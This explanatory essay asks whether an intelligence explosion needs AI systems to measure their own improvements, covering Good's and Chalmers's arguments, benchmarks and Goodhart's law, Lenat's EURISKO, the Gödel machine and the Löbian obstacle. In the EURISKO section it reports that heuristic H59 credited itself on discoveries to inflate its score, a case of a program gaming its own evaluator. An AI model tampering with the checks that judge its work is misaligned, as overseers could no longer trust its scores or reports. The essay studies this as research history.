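# Whether an intelligence explosion requires that AI can measure its own improvements

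## The argument for an intelligence explosion and where measurement enters it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-sustaining rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades afterwards, people discussed it mainly on internet forums and in popular books. The philosopher David Chalmers regretted this neglect in *The Singularity* (2010). AI companies now plan around the idea. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the policy research institute GovAI, the company Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% a few months earlier.

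One objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that a chain of ever better systems requires a way to tell which system is better, and that nobody knows how to do this for a general intelligence. Some versions of the objection are much stronger than others, and an answer to one may not answer another.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. As numbered premises the argument runs like this:

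1. People build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That AI builds a successor, a changed or new system to replace it, which is better still at designing AI.
3. The step repeats, and neither do the gains shrink nor the rounds lengthen so much that progress stalls.

If all three hold, capability rises far above the human level. Good said little about the last premise, repetition, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, describes as merely implicit in his text. Chalmers made it explicit and called the crucial assumption a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how it might fail, with a 10% increase yielding only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

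Repetition matters more than any single improvement. If the first round improves capability by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every round brings 10%, forty-nine rounds multiply capability more than a hundredfold. Both series start with the same 10% gain, so even a perfect measurement of the first round would not show which one had begun.

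Critics have mostly attacked the argument here. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the argument rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the present loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he says the data are poor and he could be wrong. Neither objection is about measurement as such, because gains could dwindle even if somebody measured each of them perfectly.

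### Time, and what "fast takeoff" adds

How long each round of improvement takes matters as much as how much it improves the AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term generation time for the time it takes to design, build, check and adopt a successor. In a 1985 illustration by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take place in four years.

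Nobody literally expects capability to pass every finite level by some fixed date, but the study's theorem shows that this would happen if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even a small fixed gain per generation is enough if the generations get shorter fast enough. If they cannot get shorter than some minimum, no gain per generation is large enough, although growth may still be faster than exponential. Such a minimum seems likely, since new chip-making equipment takes decades to develop and a new training run takes months.

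Fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI that takes between days and about a year. Its advocates have often meant the short end of that range. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying it takes "minutes, hours, or days" and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that self-improvement past a critical point takes weeks or less. Chalmers stipulated only that each step should come within decades of the one before.

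So one can believe in an intelligence explosion and reject fast takeoff. In the earlier series of 10% gains, forty-nine rounds take just under a year if each round lasts a week, but about half a century if each lasts a year. The length of a round includes any time needed to check the successor.

### Inside a single round

Good's premises do not mention measurement, which becomes relevant when we ask how the better successor is chosen. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) mathematically models the whole process that generates, evaluates, trains and deploys a successor. Some of the potential gain may be lost in this process because some outputs fail evaluation, some cannot run safely and some never reach the next system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people and automated evaluators can share the work, rather than one program rewriting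 itself, provided that the improvements made in one cycle add to the capacity for the next. An evaluator here is whatever assigns the score, whether a test suite, a proof checker, a human or another AI.

In each round of improvement, something produces candidate changes, something selects among them, and the selected change is kept. Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate in ten raises capability by 5% and each of the other nine lowers it by 1%, so that the average candidate lowers capability by 0.4%. A process that blindly adopts one candidate per round will typically lose nearly a fifth of its capability in fifty rounds. A process that tries fifty equally good candidates and keeps only the helpful ones will gain about 28%.

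The figures depend on the average candidate being harmful. If candidates are improvements on average, capability rises even when nobody checks them, and one can read Good's argument as claiming that a sufficiently capable designer would produce such candidates. But a designer whose proposals are mostly good must have gained that ability somehow, perhaps by discarding bad ideas before proposing them or by learning from past results, and in either case the selection happened earlier.

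Producing more material does not by itself direct an AI system toward improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this point about language models, which learn to reproduce the statistical patterns of text. A successor that learns to imitate its predecessor's output exactly will have the same distribution of outputs. Improvement requires a criterion that distinguishes a better mechanism from a merely different one.

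Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI's improvements raise its ability, or its successor's, to make further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with distinguishing this from ordinary progress at tasks. An AI that becomes better at translation has improved, but this doesn't contribute to recursive self-improvement unless the AI also becomes better at improving AI. That ability is hard to judge because it shows fully only in the systems the AI goes on to build.

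### Three requirements of decreasing strength

The strongest version of the objection is the scale requirement, which says that an intelligence explosion needs a number for general intelligence on a common scale, just as a thermometer can show how many degrees hotter a furnace is than bathwater. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci came close to this version in his report of a talk by Chalmers, carried by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Chalmers had argued from AI to "AI+" (beyond any human) and "AI++" (far beyond), and Pigliucci complained that he would not define any of these terms. Pigliucci was asking for definitions, and a scale would be one way to provide them.

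In *The Singularity*, Chalmers concedes that his first statement of the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He then restates the argument without that assumption, using a capacity G, which might be programming ability. The new version assumes that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. It also assumes that some capacity H that people care about, such as reasoning, rises when G rises far enough. If these assumptions hold, G and H both explode, and the argument doesn't need a definition of intelligence.

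This gives up less than it may seem to. In Chalmers's formal version G is still a function that assigns positive numbers to systems, and the proof uses their ratios. But a quantity may exist without anybody's reading it. Water boiled before anyone owned a thermometer. A defender of the scale requirement has to show that somebody must know the number for the loop to turn, and that is a further claim. (Whether such a number exists for all possible agents is the subject of research on "universal intelligence".)

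The comparison requirement is only for a reliable way to tell which of two systems is better. Chess players can do this without a theory of chess skill by playing a match. Ratings are calculated afterwards from the results, and the choice of scale is partly a convention. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. For the same matches, both scales put the players in the same order. But if a program's odds against a fixed opponent double every year, its improvement is exponential when measured by odds and linear when measured by Elo rating.

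The selection requirement is the weakest, since it is met by any process that keeps better successors more often than chance would. A plant breeder, for example, saves seed from the plants that gave the most grain. Many of her choices are wrong because some of those plants merely grew in better soil, and she may know nothing about genetics. The crop still improves over the seasons, as long as her choices favor better plants on average and the plants pass on their qualities. How strongly her choices must favor better plants is a question for the mathematics of noisy selection.

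A common scale of intelligence would make it possible to compare systems, and reliable comparisons would make it possible to select the better ones, but selection can work without reliable comparisons, and comparisons can be made without a common scale. This makes the objector's task harder than it looks. It is easy to argue that no common scale exists, but hard to show that an explosion needs one. The loop clearly does need some selection, unless the candidates are improvements on average, but then the objector has the harder task of arguing that AI research has no selection good enough.

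### Benchmarks and the things they stand for

In practice, AI developers select mostly by benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the share of tasks that a system solves. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the ability developers care about, just as the breeder's weight of grain per plant stands in for the worth of next year's crop.

Checking whether a proxy is any good requires ground truth, which means known correct answers or real outcomes to compare a judge or a test against. Ground truth is easy to get for arithmetic, but it takes two years to get for a prediction that a research idea will still look good in two years.

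Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less informative once it becomes a target of optimisation. Seed weight told the breeder something about her plants before she began to breed for it, but if she keeps selecting for it, she may get large, watery seeds and a poor harvest. A self-improving AI that selects its successors by a test score puts the same kind of pressure on the test. The argument for an intelligence explosion gets its force from repeated rounds of improvement, and each round applies that pressure again.

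### Two cases that seem to need no measurement

Biological evolution produced human intelligence, in Chalmers's words, "without requiring any antecedent intelligence or forethought". Some organisms left more surviving offspring than others, so their heritable traits became more common without any organism measuring the improvements. Intelligence spread in lineages where it helped organisms leave more offspring, although it was not itself the criterion for selection. Evolution therefore met the selection requirement but neither of the stronger ones.

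Evolution is therefore strong evidence that intelligence can rise without anyone measuring it, but much weaker evidence about how fast it can rise. Humans took more than half a billion years to evolve from the first animals, and each organism had to live in the real world for selection to test it. Chalmers mentions evolution only as a possible, indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, because he has a more direct mechanism in mind.

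Adding computing power also involves selection, though it requires no theory of intelligence. A developer can run the same AI on faster chips, run more copies of it, or train a larger version for longer. Chip engineers time their designs and keep the faster ones. During training, a program compares the model's output with a known answer, such as the next word of an existing text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. People also chose which design to enlarge based on the results of earlier experiments. Once they have established that more computing power helps on average, a loop can keep adding it without judging each addition.

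Several recent models of self-improvement track an AI's computational efficiency, the amount of work it gets from a given amount of computing, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that such models describe an explosion of AI labour rather than of intelligence. To illustrate the difference, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that one standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure in the development of language models. In the paper's own model, progress is limited by the slower of two processes, gains in efficiency and gains in capability, so efficiency gains alone cannot sustain an explosion. Its estimates nonetheless make efficiency, the easier of the two to measure, the likelier bottleneck, with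 lower returns than capability in 80% of simulated draws.

### Who has to measure, and what happens if they cannot

Saying that "we" cannot measure intelligence confuses the dispute because it leaves unclear who would need to measure it. An AI working alone would have to select its own successors or rely on a test that somebody had given it. While people remain involved, its developers can select the successors, using any mix of benchmarks, users' reactions and professional judgment that works for them. Outside forecasters want to know whether an explosion has begun or is likely, but the improvement process does not depend on their answer.

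Much of the evidence that measurement is poor concerns people outside the AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It concludes that existing benchmarks are insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It also describes a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside the companies. Developers may know more than outsiders do. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress, in a report Anthropic had commissioned, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Forecasters' ignorance is a good reason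 to doubt forecasts, including confident forecasts that nothing will happen, but it does not prevent an explosion.

There remains the difference between "cannot happen without measurement" and "happens more slowly without it". Luuk's paper contains a simulation that helps to separate them. A searcher picks the most productive available candidate with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the candidates are helpful. Its chance of picking a helpful one is

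β + (1 − β)r.

With one helpful candidate in ten, a purely random searcher succeeds 10% of the time and a searcher with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time. Poor judgement about what to try slowed the search in the simulations, where an almost random searcher took up to 82 times as long as the one with β = 0.9 to collect all the available gains. It still collected them all because the simulation tests every pick and accepts only those that raise the score. Without that test, the searcher would have had no way to keep what it found.

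Testing also takes time. Luuk made each test take a hundred times longer, as a laboratory test might compared with one on a computer, and even the perfect searcher then needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4 (the two search problems also differed somewhat in difficulty). A delay on that scale would still allow an explosion over decades in principle, but it would stretch a one-week takeoff to nearly two years, which is no longer fast.

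## Early self-improving programs and the demand for proof that a change is better

In Luuk's simulation, a helpful change always raised the score because the right answer was built in. A real self-improving program needs another way to judge its changes. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had his programs keep running scores of how useful their ideas had been. Later theorists wanted a mathematical proof that a change was an improvement before the machine made it.

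### AM and EURISKO

Lenat built AM in the mid-1970s to look for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Some proposed experiments and new definitions, and others judged the results for utility and "interestingness" (Lenat and Brown, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, 1984). AM could therefore evaluate its own results, using rules a person had written.

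AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp and created new concepts by making small edits to these programs. For example, it could generalize the definition of a set of sets by changing "set" to "list". In *EURISKO* (1983), the report on his next program, Lenat says that in hindsight AM's success looks much like a fluke. Short Lisp programs happen to correspond to useful mathematical ideas, so a large share of the edits produced useful concepts. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the share of useful edits fell. AM could not find the new heuristics it needed to go further.

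Lenat built EURISKO to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. It kept a record for everything it worked with, including heuristics, so one heuristic could modify another just as it could modify a mathematical concept. The records carried scores between 0 and 1,000, called worths. The record for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two. One measured how useful energy guns were on ships, and it fell from 500 to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that enough armor made a ship immune to them. The other measured how useful the record was to EURISKO itself, based on factors such as how little computing time it had wasted and how many modifications of it had proved useful. That score fell from 500 to 400 after a search for analogies with other weapons led to very little. The second kind of score is the one that matters for recursive self-improvement, because it is meant to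 measure how much an idea helps in finding further ideas.

The war game was *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO designed fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle, it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed many general design rules, each of which would have favored the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles, and if several held up, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others. Its fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. The organizers then changed the game's rules, and a different EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

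Sometimes fleet A beat fleet B, B beat C, and C beat A. Each battle had a clear winner, but the fleets could not be ranked by a single number for strength. In these cases EURISKO kept all the rules involved, lowered their worths somewhat and tried a very different design. It therefore made progress in a field where the scale requirement could not have been met.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours of computer time, and about every twelve hours he went through its output, deleting rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. His own judgment was therefore part of the evaluator. He also wrote that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game more than truths about naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO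 designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 people on them. The first such hit then left enough people to run the ship. This did not trouble Lenat, because he wanted to win a tournament. If he had wanted better warships, it would have been a case of Goodhart's law, with the simulated battle as the proxy.

Changing the heuristics themselves was harder. In one case EURISKO tried to generalise a rule that had often succeeded by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new rule was flagged as potentially relevant much more often than the old one, but was actually relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were bound to be too broad, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results.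 Two of the rules survived, one in altered form.

Lenat observed that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because one may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the rule is any good. If testing rules for finding rules took ten times as much effort again, programs would soon spend more time testing rules than generating them. Lenat does not report this second increase, and a program that could test concepts with less effort might keep the total down.

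EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled what it did next. Lenat had originally stored that code where the program could reach it so that it could make such edits, but he reported that they always caused bugs. He had more success with small changes elsewhere and with mutation guided by heuristics. In a simulation of evolving animals, random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress. In both versions the fittest animals reproduced, so the difference came from the quality of the candidates.

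### The rule that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see what was so good about it, but then found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 entered its own name as one of the discoverers.

People still retell this story on internet forums, and Lenat's paper confirms it. Each rule's worth depended on a record of which rules had led to which discoveries, and the rules could write to that record. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

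The drawback of protecting the evaluator is that the program can't improve the part of itself that decides what counts as an improvement. This may do no harm if the evaluator simulates battles under fixed rules, but if it relies on its author's opinions about what makes a conjecture interesting, the author's judgement limits the program unless somebody revises it. Leaving the evaluator open to change is also risky. EURISKO once produced a heuristic to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated, and by luck that heuristic was among the first eliminated.

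From these experiences Lenat concluded that a discovery program needs a field in which it can run experiments, either directly or by simulation. The study of extraterrestrial life allows neither, though he saw an advantage in its being almost wholly unexplored. A simulator also limits what a program can discover. A program that experiments in a simulated world obeying Newton's laws may rediscover those laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but it will not arrive at Einstein's. In an earlier paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*, he pointed out that a valid heuristic may become invalid as the world changes, and that if the world changes fast enough, the heuristic may not be worth relying on at all. This problem is especially relevant to a self-improving system, because each round of improvement changes the system its old rules were about.

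Lenat's account of EURISKO's victories deserves some caution. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, called AM a success because it behaved in interesting and novel ways, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, complained that Lenat had never released EURISKO's source code and that, as far as the poster knew, nobody had confirmed the results. Later comments on the post report that source code for AM, and possibly for EURISKO, has turned up in public archives. Lenat's account of H59 is easier to believe, since it makes the program look bad.

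### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a far stricter evaluator, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine begins with an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and may perform quite poorly. A proof searcher runs alongside it and works systematically through possible proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial program and whatever its designers know about its environment. Because the axioms cover the machine's own code, it can prove theorems about itself.

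A utility function defines "better". In the basic version it is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, and E stands for the expected value, given the current state of the machine and its environment. The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof that

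u(rewrite now) > u(do not rewrite now).

As soon as it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The right-hand side of this inequality includes the value of continuing to search, since a machine that does not rewrite itself now may find a better rewrite later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but that with another hour of searching the machine would find one that raises it to 130. If adopting the first would rule out the second, waiting is worth more, and the inequality is false. A machine with true axioms therefore cannot prove it and keeps searching.

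Under Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for whatever alternatives the current searcher would go on to find. The theorem follows almost directly from the condition for rewriting. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the program it ends up with is the best possible one.

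The Gödel machine must prove which of two expected rewards is larger, but it doesn't need to calculate either one or measure its own intelligence. This is the most demanding form of the comparison requirement, because the result must be certain. The proof is only as reliable as its axioms, however, and "better" means only a higher expected reward. If designers reward the machine for winning simulated naval battles, it may prove only that a change will help it win those simulations.

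Few useful changes can be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. In practice, a lack of suitable axioms rules out many proofs long before Gödel's theorem does. EURISKO once sped up a Lisp function that tests whether two structures have the same content, by making it check first whether they were the same object. It is possible to prove that this change leaves the answers the same, because an object always has the same content as itself, and the time saved follows from facts about the computer. A change in how a program learns from data is harder to prove useful, because its value depends on data that the program has not yet seen. A proof would need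 axioms that describe the world closely enough to determine whether the change helps, and nobody has such axioms for a household or a research laboratory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving system from 2025, uses test scores instead of proofs.

### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

A weak chess player playing a world champion can be nearly sure of losing, but he cannot predict how he will lose. If he could predict the champion's moves, he could play them himself. He is confident because he knows the champion's record and knows that the champion is trying to win.

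An AI that builds a cleverer successor is in much the same position. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a 2015 paper of that name. They argued that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as clever as they are. It may know that a successor pursues a certain goal and reasons soundly without knowing what the successor will conclude.

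The chess player has two advantages over the AI, though. He has past games to go by, and he can tell from the rules who won, even if he understood none of the winning moves. A new successor has no record, and its predecessor may be unable to judge its work. If the successor proposes a ten-year research program, the predecessor will see no result as clear as a checkmate during those years.

### The Löbian obstacle

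Proof seems to offer a solution, since one can sometimes prove that a system always does the right thing without knowing what it will do. But in 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the simplest version of this idea fails. They were studying "tiling agents", which approve of building agents much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose that an AI takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Before building it, the AI has to prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. It then needs only the principle that if T proves an action safe, the action *is* safe.

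People who rely on T take this principle for granted, but T cannot prove it. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system of this kind can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If T proved the principle for every statement, including "0 equals 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 equals 1. The AI can therefore apply the principle to a particular action only if it can already prove directly that the action is safe. It would have to check the successor's actions one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out.

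The AI can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If it has T and also an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can trust a successor that has only T. But that successor cannot trust another that has T, so each generation must reason in a weaker system than the last. An AI that started with ten such axioms, each asserting the reliability of T plus the axioms before it, would be down to T alone after ten generations, whereas Good's argument requires the process to speed up. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings, but they considered the puzzle only partly solved. The mathematician Samuel Alexander later proved a related result, that an idealised machine must rank above its creation on a scale he devised if it knows the creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful.

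Systems that do without proof could still undergo an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky never claimed otherwise. In the discussion under *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* he wrote that a friendly AI, one that reliably does what is good for people, needs precise self-modification and therefore a precise theory of intelligence. EURISKO represented the other approach, in which a program throws together "whatever works" until it is clever enough to take off. He thought that this approach, taken far enough, would end in catastrophe. The demand for proof came from people who wanted an explosion to be safe, and the lack of proof is a reason to fear a careless one.

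### Could any method predict a successor's ability?

Another LessWrong post, *Can we create a function that provably predicts the optimization power*, argued that the difficulty is not limited to any one system of proof. In its thought experiment, someone has a supposedly reliable method of predicting a program's optimization power, meaning how effectively it achieves goals. They put a program into a box with twenty red and twenty green balls and bet on whether it will remove more or fewer than five of the red ones. A powerful being called Mu has a copy of the prediction method. If the method rates the program highly, Mu destroys the program before it starts. If the rating is low, Mu removes the balls for the program, so the prediction is wrong in both cases.

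The author wanted such a method because an AI choosing a replacement for itself might have to run the candidate for a very long time to learn how good it would be in the distant future. The AI would therefore look for a proof instead, and the author argued that no proof is possible unless one can keep the environment from containing a copy of the prediction method.

Commenters answered that Mu doesn't exist. One pointed out that Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that the post also relied on, shows only that no procedure can judge *every* program correctly. An AI may pick its successor from among the programs it can judge. Another observed that Mu rules out only methods that must be right in every environment, so a measure of average performance across many environments is unaffected. The author defended the stricter standard by saying that one would not want to rely on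 statistics for the first self-improving AI. This is again a safety requirement, and it is much stricter than the selection requirement.

Tests can give more or less confidence that a change is better without proving it. If a new chess program and the old one were equally strong, the new one would win ten games in a row only about once in a thousand trials (leaving draws aside), so ten straight wins are a good reason to prefer it. Machine learning has always worked this way. A learning program modifies itself with every batch of data without proving anything about the outcome. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but they studied such proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

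Using probabilities instead of proofs also eases the Löbian obstacle. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market for bets on the statements. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Over time, it assigns a high probability to the claim that its own axioms will yield no contradiction in proofs up to a given length. It also learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because giving a statement a high probability is weaker than proving it.

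Both the problem and this answer to it are theoretical. The guarantees hold in the long run but provide little assurance about any particular date, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also learns to rely on later states of the same process, whereas a successor may have a quite different design. Tests can be applied to a successor of any design, but they cover only what someone has thought to test.

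### If people can tell, can an algorithm?

The measurement dispute appears more directly in two further arguments from LessWrong, which were written in separate threads and not in reply to each other.

The first is that an AI at each level of intelligence must establish the worth of the next level before it can know whether building it makes sense. Small improvements are not much of a problem, because the AI can test altered designs. But a whole new level, comparable to the step from chimpanzee to human, would be beyond what the AI could conceive. It could not know where to look for that level, how long the search would take or what resources it would need. The AI would have to use resources for simulations and proofs that it could have used for its actual goals, and it might reasonably decide not to try.

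One commenter in that thread replied that one can always assign probabilities, such as 50% to each of three claims: that improving one's intelligence is feasible with the resources available, that it doesn't take too long, and that intelligence is as useful as it seems. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in eight, and the attempt is worthwhile if the benefit is large enough. The commenter also pointed out that a hundred small improvements, each easy to check, might add up to a very large one.

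The probabilities answer only half of the objection. They can justify an attempt, but the AI must still decide afterward whether to keep the result, and it can't do that from a guess made beforehand. The argument from small steps is better, because evolution worked without any evaluation of a whole level at once. Whether small steps reach far enough is an empirical question, and the critic could reasonably doubt that they do. The costs he described are also real, but a company that spends billions on a new model can afford to spend some of that money testing whether the model is good.

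The second argument appeared in the discussion about reimplementing EURISKO. A critic argued that strong self-improvement could not work even in principle, because whether a change is an improvement depends on the world as well as the program, so a program that looked only at itself could not tell an improvement from a bug. Another participant replied that intelligence isn't magical, so if people have any way of telling whether a change to an AI is a bug or an improvement, an AI can run an algorithm that does the same.

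The reply is sound if a computer could in principle reproduce human judgement, because then no barrier could stop every machine without also stopping people. But it shows only that machines could match people. Nobody has shown that people can tell improvements from bugs in a system much cleverer than themselves. If they can't, the reply doesn't show that a machine could, so it doesn't cover the stage at which an intelligence explosion becomes interesting. J. S. Hall made a similar distinction about building minds in an analysis of self-improving AI. If people can eventually build an AI that is their equal, that AI could build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. An algorithm for judging improvements could also exist without anyone having found it.

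The critic pointed out that people judge programs partly by running them and hearing users complain. An AI could do that too, but the algorithm would then include the experiments and take as long as they take. The critic allowed that a new version could test its successor in a sealed-off copy of a computer. This method is good for many purposes, but he thought it failed for this one. Version 2 has to be judged by how well it can create version 3, which depends on how well version 3 can create version 4, and so on without end.

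His opponent had a good answer to this regress. Version 1 can set version 2 programming problems that version 1 finds hard to solve but easy to check. Factoring a large number, for example, takes much longer than multiplying the factors together, and an evaluator can use that gap to judge work it could not have done itself. A weaker judge can therefore rank stronger systems wherever checking is easier than doing, so parity with people is not quite the limit. The answer also assumes that systems that do better on checkable problems are better at building the next version. The critic's counterexample was a user interface that people find intuitive. He argued that nobody can specify this formally, and that a program could not discover it by examining itself, because it depends on the people who will use it. But he readily agreed that a machine could search for faster versions of a program whose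 task somebody had specified exactly, and he was working on such methods himself. The two sides agreed about tasks with a precise standard of success but disagreed about how much else would follow from them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson considered the matter from an investor's point of view in the essay "Fund UberTool?" of 12 November 2008. It opens the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, published as a book in 2013. Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, where each helps to improve the next and the last helps to improve the first. Such circles are a normal source of economic growth, and their bursts of rapid progress usually run out.

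Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, which claims to have found an exceptionally good circle of tools. It would keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own developers more productive until it was ready to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Progress within the company would not be enough, since many companies make progress. The investor would need a reason to believe that the returns will not dwindle as they have in nearly every earlier case.

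UberTool would also have trouble measuring which of its tools are better, because it works in secret. A firm that sells its tools soon learns this from its customers, but UberTool has to rely on what its developers can observe among themselves. This would matter little if the tools that speed up tool-making were the same ones that outsiders would find valuable, but it would be a serious handicap if the developers had spent years perfecting tools for their own peculiar way of working.

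Yudkowsky expected that economic precedent might not hold for an AI able to rewrite itself, because nothing in economic history had redesigned the intelligence doing the designing. But he did not think recursion alone was enough. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program that improved its own methods but stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. His technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, included in the 2013 book, recast the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional ability an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. A return is a ratio, so Hanson's investor could not estimate one without some measure of ability.

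## Whether general intelligence can be put on one scale

Hanson's investor would need to know how much ability each round of self-improvement adds. For a program with a single job, this is easy to measure exactly. A compiler, for example, translates source code into machine instructions, and a new version is better if its output does the same work in less time. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes an optimizing compiler applied to its own source code. It might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, then stop improving after a few more passes.

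General-purpose software is harder to judge because, as Yampolskiy observed, it may get better in one area while getting worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement. He made the point briefly, in the introduction to a paper that treats recursive self-improvement as a serious possibility, but it is one of the clearest statements of the measurement objection.

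### Gains in one domain and losses in another

Suppose two agents take tests in two environments, with scores from 0 to 1. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8. To get a single number for each agent, someone has to decide how much each environment counts.

| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
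|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A ranks higher with one set of weights and B with the other. The order changes when the first environment has five ninths of the weight. More testing would not settle which ranks higher, because the example already assumes that all four scores are exactly right. Settling it would require a reason to prefer one set of weights.

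Some comparisons hardly depend on the weights. An agent that scored 0.95 and 0.85 would beat both A and B whatever the weights. An agent that scored 0.88 and 0.85 would lose to A in the first environment, but A would score higher overall only if that environment carried more than about 96% of the weight.

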